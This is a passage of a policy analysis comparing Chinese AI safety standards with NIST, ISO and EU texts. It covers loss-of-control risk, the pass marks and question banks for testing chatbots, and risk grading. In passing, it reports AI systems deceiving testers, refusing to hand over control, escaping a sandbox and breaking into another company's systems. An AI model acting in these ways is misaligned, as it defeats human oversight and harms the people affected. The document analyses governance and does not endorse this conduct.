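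The profile has no item on loss of control. NIST's closest guidance is the AI RMF's advice on shutting down a system that does not behave as intended. A hospital could use it to write a good shutdown procedure, but it does not address a system that interferes with that procedure. A later NIST draft, from January 2025, covers powerful general-purpose models but focuses on deliberate misuse.

The ISO and IEC texts leave a similar gap. ISO/IEC 23894 lists the level of automation as a source of risk, which covers an AI that acts with too little supervision but not one that evades supervision. SC 42's technical specification on controllability is more relevant because it deals with how a controller takes over from a system. However, it assumes that engineers have built the system to hand over control when asked, while TC260's examples involve systems that did not hand it over.

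This is partly because NIST and SC 42 published these texts in early 2023, when chatbots inventing quotations were a more pressing problem than agents breaking into other companies' systems.

The best Western counterpart comes from the EU, whose AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they have done so. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and they hope it can become a starting point for global standards.

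The code names four systemic risks that companies must always consider: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources it lists include deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed.

This is very close to the Chinese framework. TC260 mentions self-replication and power-seeking in version 1.0, ten months before the European code, and deception and self-improvement in version 3.0, fourteen months after it. The overlap could have arisen without copying, because researchers had been discussing all four risks publicly for years.

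The European code and TC260's standards align nearly as closely on weapons. The code addresses AI that lowers barriers to entry for malicious actors, and TC260 addresses AI that lowers the requirements for non-experts. The code also covers AI that makes an attack more damaging, which matters if the attacker is already an expert.

The code and TC260's version 3.0 both name the risk, but the consequences for developers differ. A company that signs the code commits to deciding in advance how much risk it will accept, testing its models against that level, and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the American evaluation group METR wrote from the point of view of an imaginary developer, shows the kind of document this produces. It defines loss of control and CBRN risk separately so that the developer can set a different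 limit for each. TC260's version 3.0 gives developers good reasons to worry about loss of control but leaves them to work out how much risk is unacceptable.

The EU's code is legally closer to TC260's generative AI standard than to TC260's framework, because signing it is voluntary but the underlying duties are mandatory. The EU included catastrophic risks in this kind of text before China, which started with the political content of models' answers.

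### The Shanghai framework and the companies' own

A more detailed Chinese text comes from outside TC260. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. The framework is voluntary and is meant for developers of general-purpose AI.

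The Shanghai framework uses two kinds of threshold. A *red line* marks a level of risk that nobody should tolerate. A *yellow line* comes earlier and serves as a warning. Together they divide models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and restrict how people can use the model |
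| Red | Suspend development, release or both |

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers together the environment in which people will use it, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. Suppose a model can give expert help with growing viruses. It might stay in the yellow zone if only ten approved users could use it in a locked laboratory. If the developer published the weights, anyone with a good enough computer could use the same capability, and the model might cross the red line.

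The laboratory also applied its method to Chinese and Western models and published the results in July 2025. The results cover seven areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale persuasion, which mainly concern misuse, and self-replication, deception, collusion between AIs, and AI research that runs without human control, which mainly concern loss of control.

No model crossed a red line. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had reached the yellow zone. For persuasion, most models were in the yellow zone. The laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

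Leaving that last question open is a good sign, because a report written for publicity would have claimed a pass. But the results are now well out of date. None of the models had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks, but a year later an agent broke into Hugging Face.

Western companies use similar methods. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" at which its models could do severe harm without extra safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented a third version of the company's framework that covered more kinds of risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from particular catastrophic outcomes in chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta refused to sign the EU's code in July 2025, but the second version of its framework covers three of the code's four risks.

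The Shanghai framework therefore resembles those of Western AI companies. It covers similar risks and also emphasizes biological and chemical weapons over nuclear ones. That emphasis makes sense because a nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which an AI model cannot supply. Like the companies' capability levels, the framework's zones link test results to decisions that the developer made beforehand.

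The important difference is who makes the commitment. Google DeepMind and Meta wrote their frameworks for their own models, so the public can at least accuse them of breaking their commitments. The Shanghai laboratory wrote its framework mainly for others to use, so Moonshot or DeepSeek could release a model in the red zone without breaking any commitment it had made.

### Why older risk standards fit frontier models poorly

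*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the companies' frontier safety frameworks with established risk management standards. An ISO standard starts with an organisation and its objectives, while a frontier framework starts with a capability that could hurt people anywhere. A company with ISO/IEC 42001 certification might therefore still need a frontier framework.

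A hospital using ISO 31000 for its triage chatbot knows what the chatbot is for and who will use it. The hospital can estimate how often the chatbot misses a heart attack, because heart attacks are common and doctors record them. It can then compare the harm with the benefit and decide how much risk to accept.

The same steps give much less guidance to the developer of a frontier model:

- The developer doesn't know what the model will be for, since customers will find uses that nobody planned. It may not even know what the model can do until it has finished training it.
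- There is no record from which to estimate the chance of a disaster. No AI has yet escaped human control for good, so the observed frequency is zero, which is also what it would be the day before the first time.
- Most of the harm would fall on outsiders. ISO defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, and a company could meet nearly all of its objectives right up to the moment it released something catastrophic.

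Capability thresholds can trigger safeguards without anyone having to agree on the probability of misuse. A developer may be unable to calculate the chance that a terrorist will use its model to make a pathogen, but it can test whether the model gives a novice useful help with the difficult steps. If it does, the safeguards take effect.

The ISO texts are still useful. They are often stronger than company frameworks in areas such as assigning accountability, keeping records and checking later that people did what they promised. The Shanghai framework combines the two approaches. It follows the usual ISO steps but uses red and yellow lines to decide which risks are acceptable. An update to ISO/IEC 23894 could do much the same.

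### For foreign readers or Chinese ones?

A sceptic might accept that the Chinese and Western documents use matching language on loss of control, but doubt that it means much. On this view, the Chinese passages are diplomacy. They let China appear responsible at international meetings and encourage Americans to believe that both sides want the same thing, but place no burden on Chinese companies.

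Some evidence supports this. TC260 presented its first framework as a way to carry out a diplomatic initiative, and version 3.0 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads. Thorbecke thinks the English text of version 3.0 was "clearly aimed for Western audiences". Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings about AI as fearmongering, and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

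The English text is weak evidence that the framework is aimed at a foreign audience, because all three versions had one. Sheehan and Singer offer better evidence that the audience is domestic. They cite the domestic launch of version 2.0 and the Chinese standards that followed version 1.0. They also note that at the UN meetings a week after version 2.0 came out, China introduced an initiative on spreading AI through the economy and did not present the safety framework. The framework also asks the regulators of individual industries to adapt its system for grading risks, which suggests a domestic audience.

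Chinese commentary also suggests that version 2.0 has a domestic audience. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in Chinese that it brought existential risks, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour, into policy considerations. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Chinese officials have a strong incentive to adopt a phrase once Xi has used it.

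Sheehan and Singer also suggest that the Party might be sincere because an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. A government that controls what chatbots teach about history is unlikely to accept an AI that ignores instructions.

Writing about version 2.0, the newsletter Geopolitechs offered a less flattering explanation. It argued that the CAC had become wary of new binding rules on AI and used the yearly framework to stay influential without them. This could easily be true as well, since an agency can want to keep its influence and still worry about AI.

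So the audience is probably mostly Chinese, but Carnegie offers weaker evidence on whether the text has any practical effect. The labelling standards that followed version 1.0 don't show that TC260 can turn a paragraph about runaway AI into requirements for engineers.

The CAC and other agencies provided better evidence in May 2026, when they issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to discover, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. That phrase may cover ordinary malfunctions as well as agents that resist their users, but the duty to block and recover would help in both cases. Mandatory standards for agents would be even stronger evidence.

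Testing is further behind. In the report republished by 央广网, CAC official Wang Zhiwei admitted that China lacked regular professional tests for poisoned data and for the strength of models' safety guardrails, which should stop a chatbot from helping to make a weapon. Sheehan and Singer had judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one, and Wang's admission eleven months later suggests that the gap had not closed.

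Chinese companies have begun to discuss the problem in public. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Employees of ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda with a section on assessing the risk of losing control. These contributions fall well short of published tests with thresholds, and the most detailed Chinese results of that kind came from the Shanghai laboratory. The public learned from foreign testers that Kimi K3 had got out of its sandbox.

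Some in the industry think the danger has not reached them yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and said developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but this approach would test safeguards by increasing the danger.

Xu may also be underestimating how far Chinese developers have come. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many Westerners realise, partly because its researchers describe the work in different terms. A foreign analyst who searched Chinese papers only for a translation of "recursive self-improvement" could miss much of it.

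CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) gives a more moderate account, in which Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That fits what TC260 has written. TC260 now describes models that deceive their testers, and it proposes more monitoring, better warnings and an emergency plan in response. The Shanghai framework includes the possibility that a developer should stop.

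## Risk grades, pass marks and tests

Holding back a model for being too dangerous requires a way to measure the danger and a limit on how much is acceptable. TC260's generative AI standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has both for ordinary chatbots. It sets out sample sizes, question banks and percentages, which make it the best place to look for shared tests and shared limits, the fourth and fifth steps of convergence.

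The main text sets the 5% limit on bad content in a data source and the 90% pass mark for a model's answers. Almost all the other numbers come from Appendix B, which TC260 labels "for reference", so a provider could in theory use another method. But the main text refers to the appendix for the test of answers, and an official reviewing the results would probably expect the appendix's method.

### Checking the training data

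A Chinese company that wants to launch a general chatbot first samples every source it plans to use, such as a web domain, a data vendor or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the company must not collect data from that source. It samples again after collecting the data, and cannot train on any source that now exceeds 5%.

TC260 does not fix the size of these samples. A company that checked only 20 pages could accept a source with one bad page, since one in 20 is exactly 5%. If 10% of a website's pages were bad, a sample of 20 would contain at most one bad page, and so pass, about four times in ten.

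The company then filters all its data with keywords, with classification models (software that sorts text or images into categories) and by hand. Appendix B sets two tests of the result:

- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each kind of data, such as text or images. At least 96% must be clean.
- Software checks at least 10% of all the data. At least 98% must be clean.

TC260 does not explain why the software test has the higher pass mark. One likely reason is that the company has already filtered the data with similar software, so the test will find little that the filter missed, while human reviewers notice things that a keyword list does not.

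No failures are allowed for personal information. In CSET's translation, an assessor draws another 4,000 items, and every one that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another lawful basis. On paper, a sample of 4,000 can pass the content check with 160 items that incite subversion of the state, while a single phone number that the company had no right to use would fail the personal information check. Licences must also comply without exception. The assessor checks at least a tenth of the open datasets, and all of them must pass.

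### Building the question banks

Next the company prepares its test materials.

| What the provider builds | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each of the 8 risks in A.1; 100 for each of the 9 in A.2 | Weekly |
| Questions to test the content of answers | 2,000 | 50 for each of the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2; 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
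| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each listed subject | Monthly |

To test the model's answers, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank of 2,000 and has people judge the answers. It also draws at least 1,000 questions and has software judge the answers. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of answers must pass in each test.

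The refusal test uses at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Western laboratories also measure both kinds of mistake.

The manual checks don't require an enormous amount of work. For a text-only chatbot, people have to judge 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers and 600 refusals. At a minute each, these 5,600 judgements would take one person about 93 hours, not counting the privacy checks.

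TC260 has standardised the length of the test, its subjects and the pass mark, but each provider writes its own questions, which makes scores hard to compare. If a company in Hangzhou scores 96% and one in Shenzhen scores 92%, the second may have written harder questions. The fourth step of convergence is therefore incomplete even within China.

The 90% mark is stricter than it looks, however, because it applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. A provider can still filter that output, so if a model fails one test question in ten, users won't necessarily see one bad answer in ten. The test questions are also meant to provoke bad answers, while most people ask chatbots about everyday matters such as homework or cooking.

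### What a 90% pass mark lets through

The minimum coverage of the main bank is easy to work out:

17 risks × 50 questions = 850

14 risks × 20 questions = 280

850 + 280 = 1,130

The bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, so the provider can spread the remaining 870 over the risks as it likes.

Danger to a person's physical or mental health is one of the 14 risks that need only 20 questions. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to all 20, such as recommending bleach for a sore throat, and answers the other 1,980 questions in the bank correctly. It would score 99% on the whole bank. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about ten on health, so the expected score would also be 99%. The model would pass comfortably despite failing every question on a risk that could kill someone.

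The same model could give 200 bad answers to the 2,000 questions and still reach the 90% pass mark. It could fail every question on ten of the 14 smaller risks, or all 50 questions on each of four political risks, so the pass mark does not protect the Party's priorities very well either. The refusal test helps a little. In a bank of 500, a model that answered all 20 forbidden questions on one risk and refused the rest would pass with a refusal rate of 96%, but if it answered all 20 on two risks, it would refuse only 92% and fail.

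A provider that cared about health could add more health questions, and a regulator could invoke a separate clause requiring medical services to have protection suited to their risk, but the arithmetic requires neither step.

Then there is chance. If a model passes 900 of 1,000 questions, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or just under one percentage point. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the model's true pass rate on questions of this kind probably lies between 88.1% and 91.9%. (If the aim is only to predict its score on a bank of exactly 2,000, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points, because the provider has already asked half of the questions.)

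Appendix B makes no allowance for sampling error. A model with a true rate of 89% would reach 90% in about one sample in six. The model must pass with human judges and again with software, which makes a lucky pass much less likely, but a provider that kept drawing new samples would eventually get one.

TC260 could fix this by setting a separate pass mark for each risk, but it would also need a much larger question bank. Twenty questions per risk are too few, because a model that passed 18 of them would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

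An average pass rate works well for common, fairly minor harms, such as insults about someone's home province, but poorly for rare catastrophes, which is why frontier developers use capability thresholds for those.

### Passing on one side and failing on the other

NIST sets no equivalent to TC260's 90% pass mark, because it leaves risk tolerance to each organisation and the laws that apply to it. Under the NIST framework, a company could adopt 90% as its own pass mark, choose 99.9% instead, or decide that one dangerous medical answer stops the launch.

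A company can fail an ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit, but the audit examines its management system and doesn't require anyone to test its chatbot with 1,000 questions.

Suppose a Seattle company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and keeps careful records under the four NIST functions. Its chatbot refuses to help with terrorism or racist abuse but talks freely about overthrowing the Communist Party, the national image and independence for Taiwan. If the chatbot were tested in China on a main bank of 2,000 questions, with 50 on each of those three subjects, it could fail all 150 and still pass with 92.5%, provided it made no other mistakes.

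The chatbot then takes the refusal test, which has a bank of 500 questions that it should refuse, including 20 on each of the three subjects. It answers those 60, so its refusal rate is 88% and it falls well short of the 95% needed to pass. The 90% mark is the best-known number in the standard, but the refusal test is a bigger obstacle for this chatbot.

A Chinese provider whose chatbot passes every Chinese test would still be refused an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if its senior managers never reviewed the AI work and nobody audited the management system internally. None of the 22 sets of requirements in GB/T 45654-2025 calls for such reviews or audits. The NIST framework is voluntary, so nobody can fail it, but a company that used it seriously would not accept 20 dangerous answers because another 1,980 were harmless.

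Chinese and Western assessment methods are more alike than their thresholds. Only three of the 22 assessments in Appendix B have a percentage pass mark. In most of the others, an assessor reads policies, contracts and logs, looks at the chatbot's interface, or interviews staff, such as the person in charge of intellectual property. An ISO auditor does much the same. A company could show both assessors the same training records for its data labellers and the same complaints log, but it would have to show separately that the chatbot is good enough.

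### Five grades of risk

TC260's other text, the AI Safety Governance Framework, grades risk instead of setting pass marks. Version 1.0 had only the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 introduced five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious, and three factors for choosing among them:

- *Application scenario*: where people use the system and what depends on it.
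- *Level of intelligence*: how capable and autonomous it is.
- *Scale*: how widely people use it.

In version 3.0, TC260 keeps the three factors and asks for countermeasures that match the grade.

A draft national standard of July 2026 would turn this into a procedure. Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, lists it as a draft for comments. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026), an assessor first classifies an application by its scenario, its intelligence and its task, such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control. The assessor then grades the application by how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and the strictest grade applies to the whole application.

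The page gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, but TC260 probably meant 13 September 2026, which is exactly 60 days after the draft came out.

The hospital's triage chatbot is an example of how grading works. The scenario is emergency care, where mistakes can kill. Its intelligence is limited, because it suggests a priority and a nurse decides. Its scale is one hospital with 200 patients a day, or 73,000 a year. If one patient in 100 is having a heart attack and the chatbot misses one in 100 of those, it will miss about seven a year. The nurse should catch most of these cases, but perhaps not all.

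The draft's appendix sorts risks into five domains. One reasonable set of grades, for illustration, would be:

| Domain | What could go wrong | Likelihood | Severity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker takes the chatbot offline for an evening | Low | Nurses sort patients by hand | Low |
| Information | Patients' records leak | Low | Lasting harm to thousands | Considerable |
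| Physical world | The chatbot and the nurse both miss a heart attack | Perhaps once a year | Death | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Junior nurses never learn to judge urgency | High | Slow and reversible | Moderate |
| Ethics | Patients from poor villages wait longer | Medium | Unfair, sometimes dangerous | Considerable |

The strictest grade is "major", so the chatbot as a whole is a major risk. Averaging the grades would have given "considerable", because the harmless evening offline would have partly offset the missed heart attack.

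TC260's draft grading standard determines the grade by the worst result, even if only one risk is severe, whereas under its generative AI standard, good answers on other subjects can hide such a risk.

The grade changes when these factors change. A chatbot that only booked skin appointments would probably be a low or moderate risk. If the triage chatbot sorted patients without a nurse, a death would be more likely. If 500 hospitals used it, one faulty update could harm patients in all of them on the same night, and that harm could fairly be called "extremely serious". The draft lists task rather than scale as a dimension for classification, but scale would still affect severity.

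Another assessor could reasonably grade the leak of records as "major", however, and words such as "considerable" are too vague to resolve the disagreement. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents define similar terms with numbers. The rules have four levels, and an incident at the "relatively major" level, such as a leak affecting a million people or direct losses above 5 million yuan, requires a report within four hours, according to Inside Privacy (2025), a law blog. TC260 will need equally firm definitions if it wants two assessors to agree on a grade.

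DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) points out that the EU's AI Act has four risk levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), each with its own requirements. The triage chatbot would be high-risk under the Act because of its use, whereas China's draft would only give it a grade, to which regulators could attach duties later.

China Briefing says multinationals may be able to reuse their European risk registers, impact assessments and monitoring systems in China, but warns them not to assume that the two systems are equivalent. That is sensible advice, because the record of what might go wrong at the hospital would be much the same in both places, but the risk grade would differ.

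### How a recommended number gains force

GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, so a provider does not break the law merely by scoring 89%, which is below the pass mark. The pass mark matters in practice because the standard supports a compulsory filing.

Filing is now routine. Providers had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC by the end of 2025 and added 48 services in March 2026 alone, according to China Briefing. Specialist firms reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle the filing and assessment of one service, which Alibaba can easily afford and most start-ups can manage. It is hard to judge how strict the process is without knowing how many applicants the CAC turned away, since the registrations could reflect either lenient assessment or well-prepared applicants.

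The law behind the standard has become harsher. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and added its first article on AI, which supports both development and safety oversight. Inside Privacy reports that fines can now reach 10 million yuan for an organisation and 1 million for an individual in the most serious cases. The AI article does not detail how it will be implemented, and the fines apply to breaches of the law, not to poor scores in a TC260 test. However, a company that trained a model on people's medical records without permission could both fail the standard's privacy check and break the data protection law, which carries fines of up to 5% of turnover.

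Customers can add pressure too. China Briefing expects that state-owned companies may ask bidders to conform to the grading standard before any law requires it. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who compared TC260's framework to a ruler, said in the same state television interview, republished by 杭州网, that companies that follow the framework voluntarily should earn more consumer trust.

CSET's translators doubt that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, but they do not say which measures they mean. The pass marks seem a poor candidate, since companies can manage 93 hours of checking. The privacy test is a better candidate. A company that trains on billions of web pages cannot ask everyone named on them for consent, so it will fail an honest check of 4,000 items unless it has another lawful basis for using nearly all of that personal information.

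The standard is also weak on updates. It requires providers to conduct an in-house safety assessment after each important update, but lets them decide which updates are important. A company that changes its model every few weeks therefore has an incentive to classify most changes as minor.

In the report republished by 央广网, Li Yangchun, an official at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told state television that the content, scope and scenarios of tests should change as AI develops. The monthly updates to the question banks fit that aim. The percentages are harder to adjust, because TC260 took more than a year to turn its technical document into a national standard.

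### Mandatory standards for agents and companions

TC260 is preparing two mandatory AI standards, which would be binding even without the filing procedure. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* describes both projects, which the committee's new AI working group discussed in Zhuhai in spring 2026.

The draft standard for humanlike companions covers chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It has a basic and an enhanced level and deals with data, content and risk management. The drafters argued about dependence on the chatbot, the protection of children and how a user can make a companion forget something. They also thought the two levels might be too coarse. The CAC and other agencies issued binding measures on such services in April 2026, so the draft needs substantial changes to match them. Leaders of the working group expect approval in April 2027.

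The CAC itself proposed the other standard, on agents, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. It would cover agents that carry out tasks by using tools on a phone, on a computer or in the cloud. Their makers and operators would have to control what an agent can access, keep logs, bring in a person for high-risk operations, block abnormal behaviour and be able to shut the agent down in an emergency. These are the first planned requirements that would oblige engineers to act on TC260's warnings about agents getting out of control.

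Some participants objected that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent", that the technology is immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The first objection is the strongest. A company can test whether its product shuts down on command, but it does not know whether the test is required if it cannot tell whether the product is an agent.

Neither project has a counterpart at NIST, which cannot issue mandatory standards for companies. The shutdown requirement would still be a good subject for a shared test, because the result does not depend on politics. A tester in either country could give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway and check whether it stops.

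### A common exam, and the missing joint test

China's industry ministry, which is separate from the CAC, may address the problem of providers writing their own test questions. In July 2026 a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests that produces comparable scores. The centre wanted a standardised platform because it thought existing frameworks fell short. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the centre published its call on a Monday and wanted applications by Tuesday, a deadline that would have been short even for a domestic company.

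The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025, which the research centre helped draft, also has 31 risks in five categories, so the benchmark very likely uses the same list.

The centre's methods go further than the standard's question banks. It plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. It also wants to measure hallucinations, data leaks and resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), all of which Western evaluators measure too. If the centre published its methods, a laboratory in London could repeat much of the work, even if it disagreed with the section on values.

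As of December 2026, Chinese and Western official bodies do not appear to have published a joint test of an AI model. NIST's evaluation centre has tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has tested Western models alongside Chinese ones, but each chose its own questions and judged the answers by its own rules.

The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a Western non-profit, comes closest to a common scale. It gave eight Western and Chinese developers US-style letter grades based on the same 35 indicators. The best overall grade was C+. Meta and DeepSeek both got a D, with scores of 1.10 and 1.02, and Alibaba Cloud came last with a D-. All three got a D+ on current harms, but on safety frameworks Meta got a D+ and both Chinese companies got an F.

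These grades are a year old and mostly concern how a company behaves, so they cannot replace a test of its model. They show that one set of criteria can cover both countries' companies. They also show that nationality does not fully explain a company's grade, since Meta finished much nearer to DeepSeek than to the leading American companies. But Chinese bodies did not agree to the criteria, and a Chinese regulator has no reason to accept the grades.

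A joint test could start with part of TC260's main question bank. Leaving out the eight items in A.1 reduces the minimum number of questions from 1,130 to 730. The remaining questions cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individuals and bad advice from sensitive services. A Chinese and a Western laboratory could put the same 730 questions to the same model, mark the answers separately and compare the results. They would probably agree on questions about bleach but disagree on what counts as discrimination or a breach of business ethics. Each country could keep its own pass mark, so they would reach the fourth step of convergence without the fifth.

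The laboratories would have to keep the questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. They would also have to ask every question in both Chinese and English. Kimi K2 Thinking gave noticeably different political answers in the two languages, and a model could also answer medical questions carefully in one language but not the other.

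## Where Chinese and Western experts already write standards together

Chinese and Western experts have been writing standards together since ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017. In 2020 ISO listed six published standards and 31 participating countries for the subcommittee. In April 2026 more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts discussed its work at a meeting in Singapore, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. At the meeting, Singapore proposed an international method for testing generative AI. Chinese and Western official bodies have not published a joint test of an AI model, but if SC 42 adopts a detailed enough method, laboratories in Shanghai and London could follow the same procedure.

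SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, also has an American secretariat, but it scheduled its November 2025 plenary for Chengdu (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025*, 2025). China's 2025 action plan on global AI governance names ISO and IEC as places to seek consensus on standards, according to SESEC (2025).

### Five ways to take part

A country can send 50 people to a meeting and change nothing, so it helps to separate the degrees of participation.

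| Degree | Who does it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Observer countries and partner organisations | They read drafts and attend meetings, but have no vote in the committee |
| Commenting | National bodies, often passing on points from people at home | They propose changes, and the drafters must respond |
| Drafting | Experts whom national bodies nominate to a working group | They write the text and argue over it |
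| Leading | The project leader | Keeps the draft and suggests how to settle each comment |
| Voting | Participating national bodies, with one vote each | They decide whether a project starts and whether ISO and IEC publish the result |

Drafting may matter more from day to day than voting, which is the most formal kind of power. If nobody objects to a sentence that an expert writes early on, 35 countries may approve it two years later. Under ISO's rules, experts in a working group act in a personal capacity, but an engineer is unlikely to disregard the wishes of an employer and a government that both want a clause.

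People outside the committee can also have some influence. Suppose a nurse in Britain thinks a draft standard on generative AI has too little about tired staff who trust a triage chatbot. She can say so on the comment page of BSI, the British standards body. If the British committee agrees with her, it can submit her point as a British comment. The working group then has to accept it, amend it or give a reason for rejecting it, and the Chinese experts in the group can argue for or against it.

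### The generative AI guideline

On 24 November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China had worked with several countries on a guideline for generative AI risks such as deepfakes and poisoned models. The title given by Xinhua's Chinese site (新华网) matches ISO/IEC TS 25568, an SC 42 project that is still a draft. Xinhua's English report, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), makes the guideline sound finished by saying the countries had "jointly developed" it.

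The project shows how a standard gets from proposal to publication:

1. *Proposal.* The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) put the idea forward on a form dated 8 April 2024, SAC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). It nominated Qing An of Alibaba as project leader. By October the proposal had become SC 42's own, and members voted on it from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Under ISO's rules, a project in a committee of this size needs two-thirds of the votes and at least five countries willing to supply experts, so China could not have started it alone.
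2. *Preparation.* A working group on trustworthiness writes the early drafts, which is when a single expert can most easily change the text. When the group circulated the outline in June 2024, its convenor was David Filip, for Ireland's standards body. The project formally reached the preparatory stage on 21 July 2025, according to ISO/IEC.
3. *Committee draft.* The draft went to national bodies on 8 May 2026, as ISO/IEC recorded. They can now ask for changes, but each country has to agree on its comments first.
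4. *Approval.* Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support the final text. A full international standard would also need a wider vote among ISO's and IEC's members. SC 42 chose a technical specification, a lighter type of document that suits a subject still in flux.
5. *Publication.* ISO and IEC publish the text, and any country can then adopt it.

ISO lists the project at the committee stage. Under the original plan, the committee draft was due by August 2025 and the final text by January 2027. The draft was almost nine months late, so if the remaining steps take as long as planned, the final text will be published around October 2027.

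The Chinese proposal was reasonable on its merits. It argued that ISO/IEC 23894 lists no risk sources specific to generative AI, that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for them, and that neither makes clear who should deal with which risk. For example, a company that trains a model cannot easily watch for malicious users of another company's app, so the proposal's outline assigns that work to the companies providing the service.

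China also needed other countries' cooperation after the vote. SC 42 takes most of its formal decisions without opposition. Its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), from a meeting in Versailles, lists 34 decisions, all unanimous unless otherwise noted. A determined minority can therefore slow decisions down, because a chair who wants unanimity has to listen to it.

### Two Chinese committees with one secretariat

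SAC/TC28/SC42 represents China in SC 42 and mirrors that international subcommittee, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). TC260 is a separate committee and does not have this role. A mirror committee gathers a country's experts, agrees on comments and recommends how to vote. Germany has one too, and DIN, the German standards body, assigns TS 25568 to its own group on trustworthiness.

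TC260 is China's mirror committee for SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security and privacy. SC 27 is responsible for ISO/IEC 27090, on attacks against AI systems, and ISO/IEC 27091, on privacy in AI. The generative AI guideline is supposed to refer to both, so TC260's experts can influence parts of the guideline through SC 27, even though another Chinese committee deals with SC 42.

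The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariat of China's SC 42 mirror committee, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), and it also runs TC260's secretariat. The people who organise work on China's domestic security rules are therefore colleagues of those who organise its comments on international AI standards. Keeping Chinese experts out of SC 42 would cut off a fairly direct channel to TC260.

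### One management standard in three places

China issued ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081-2024, on 28 November 2024, eleven months after ISO and IEC published the original. The foreword of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the text as equivalent to the international one, with minimal editorial changes such as a shorter title, which Chinese standards practice treats as an identical adoption. CESI, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant were among the drafters.

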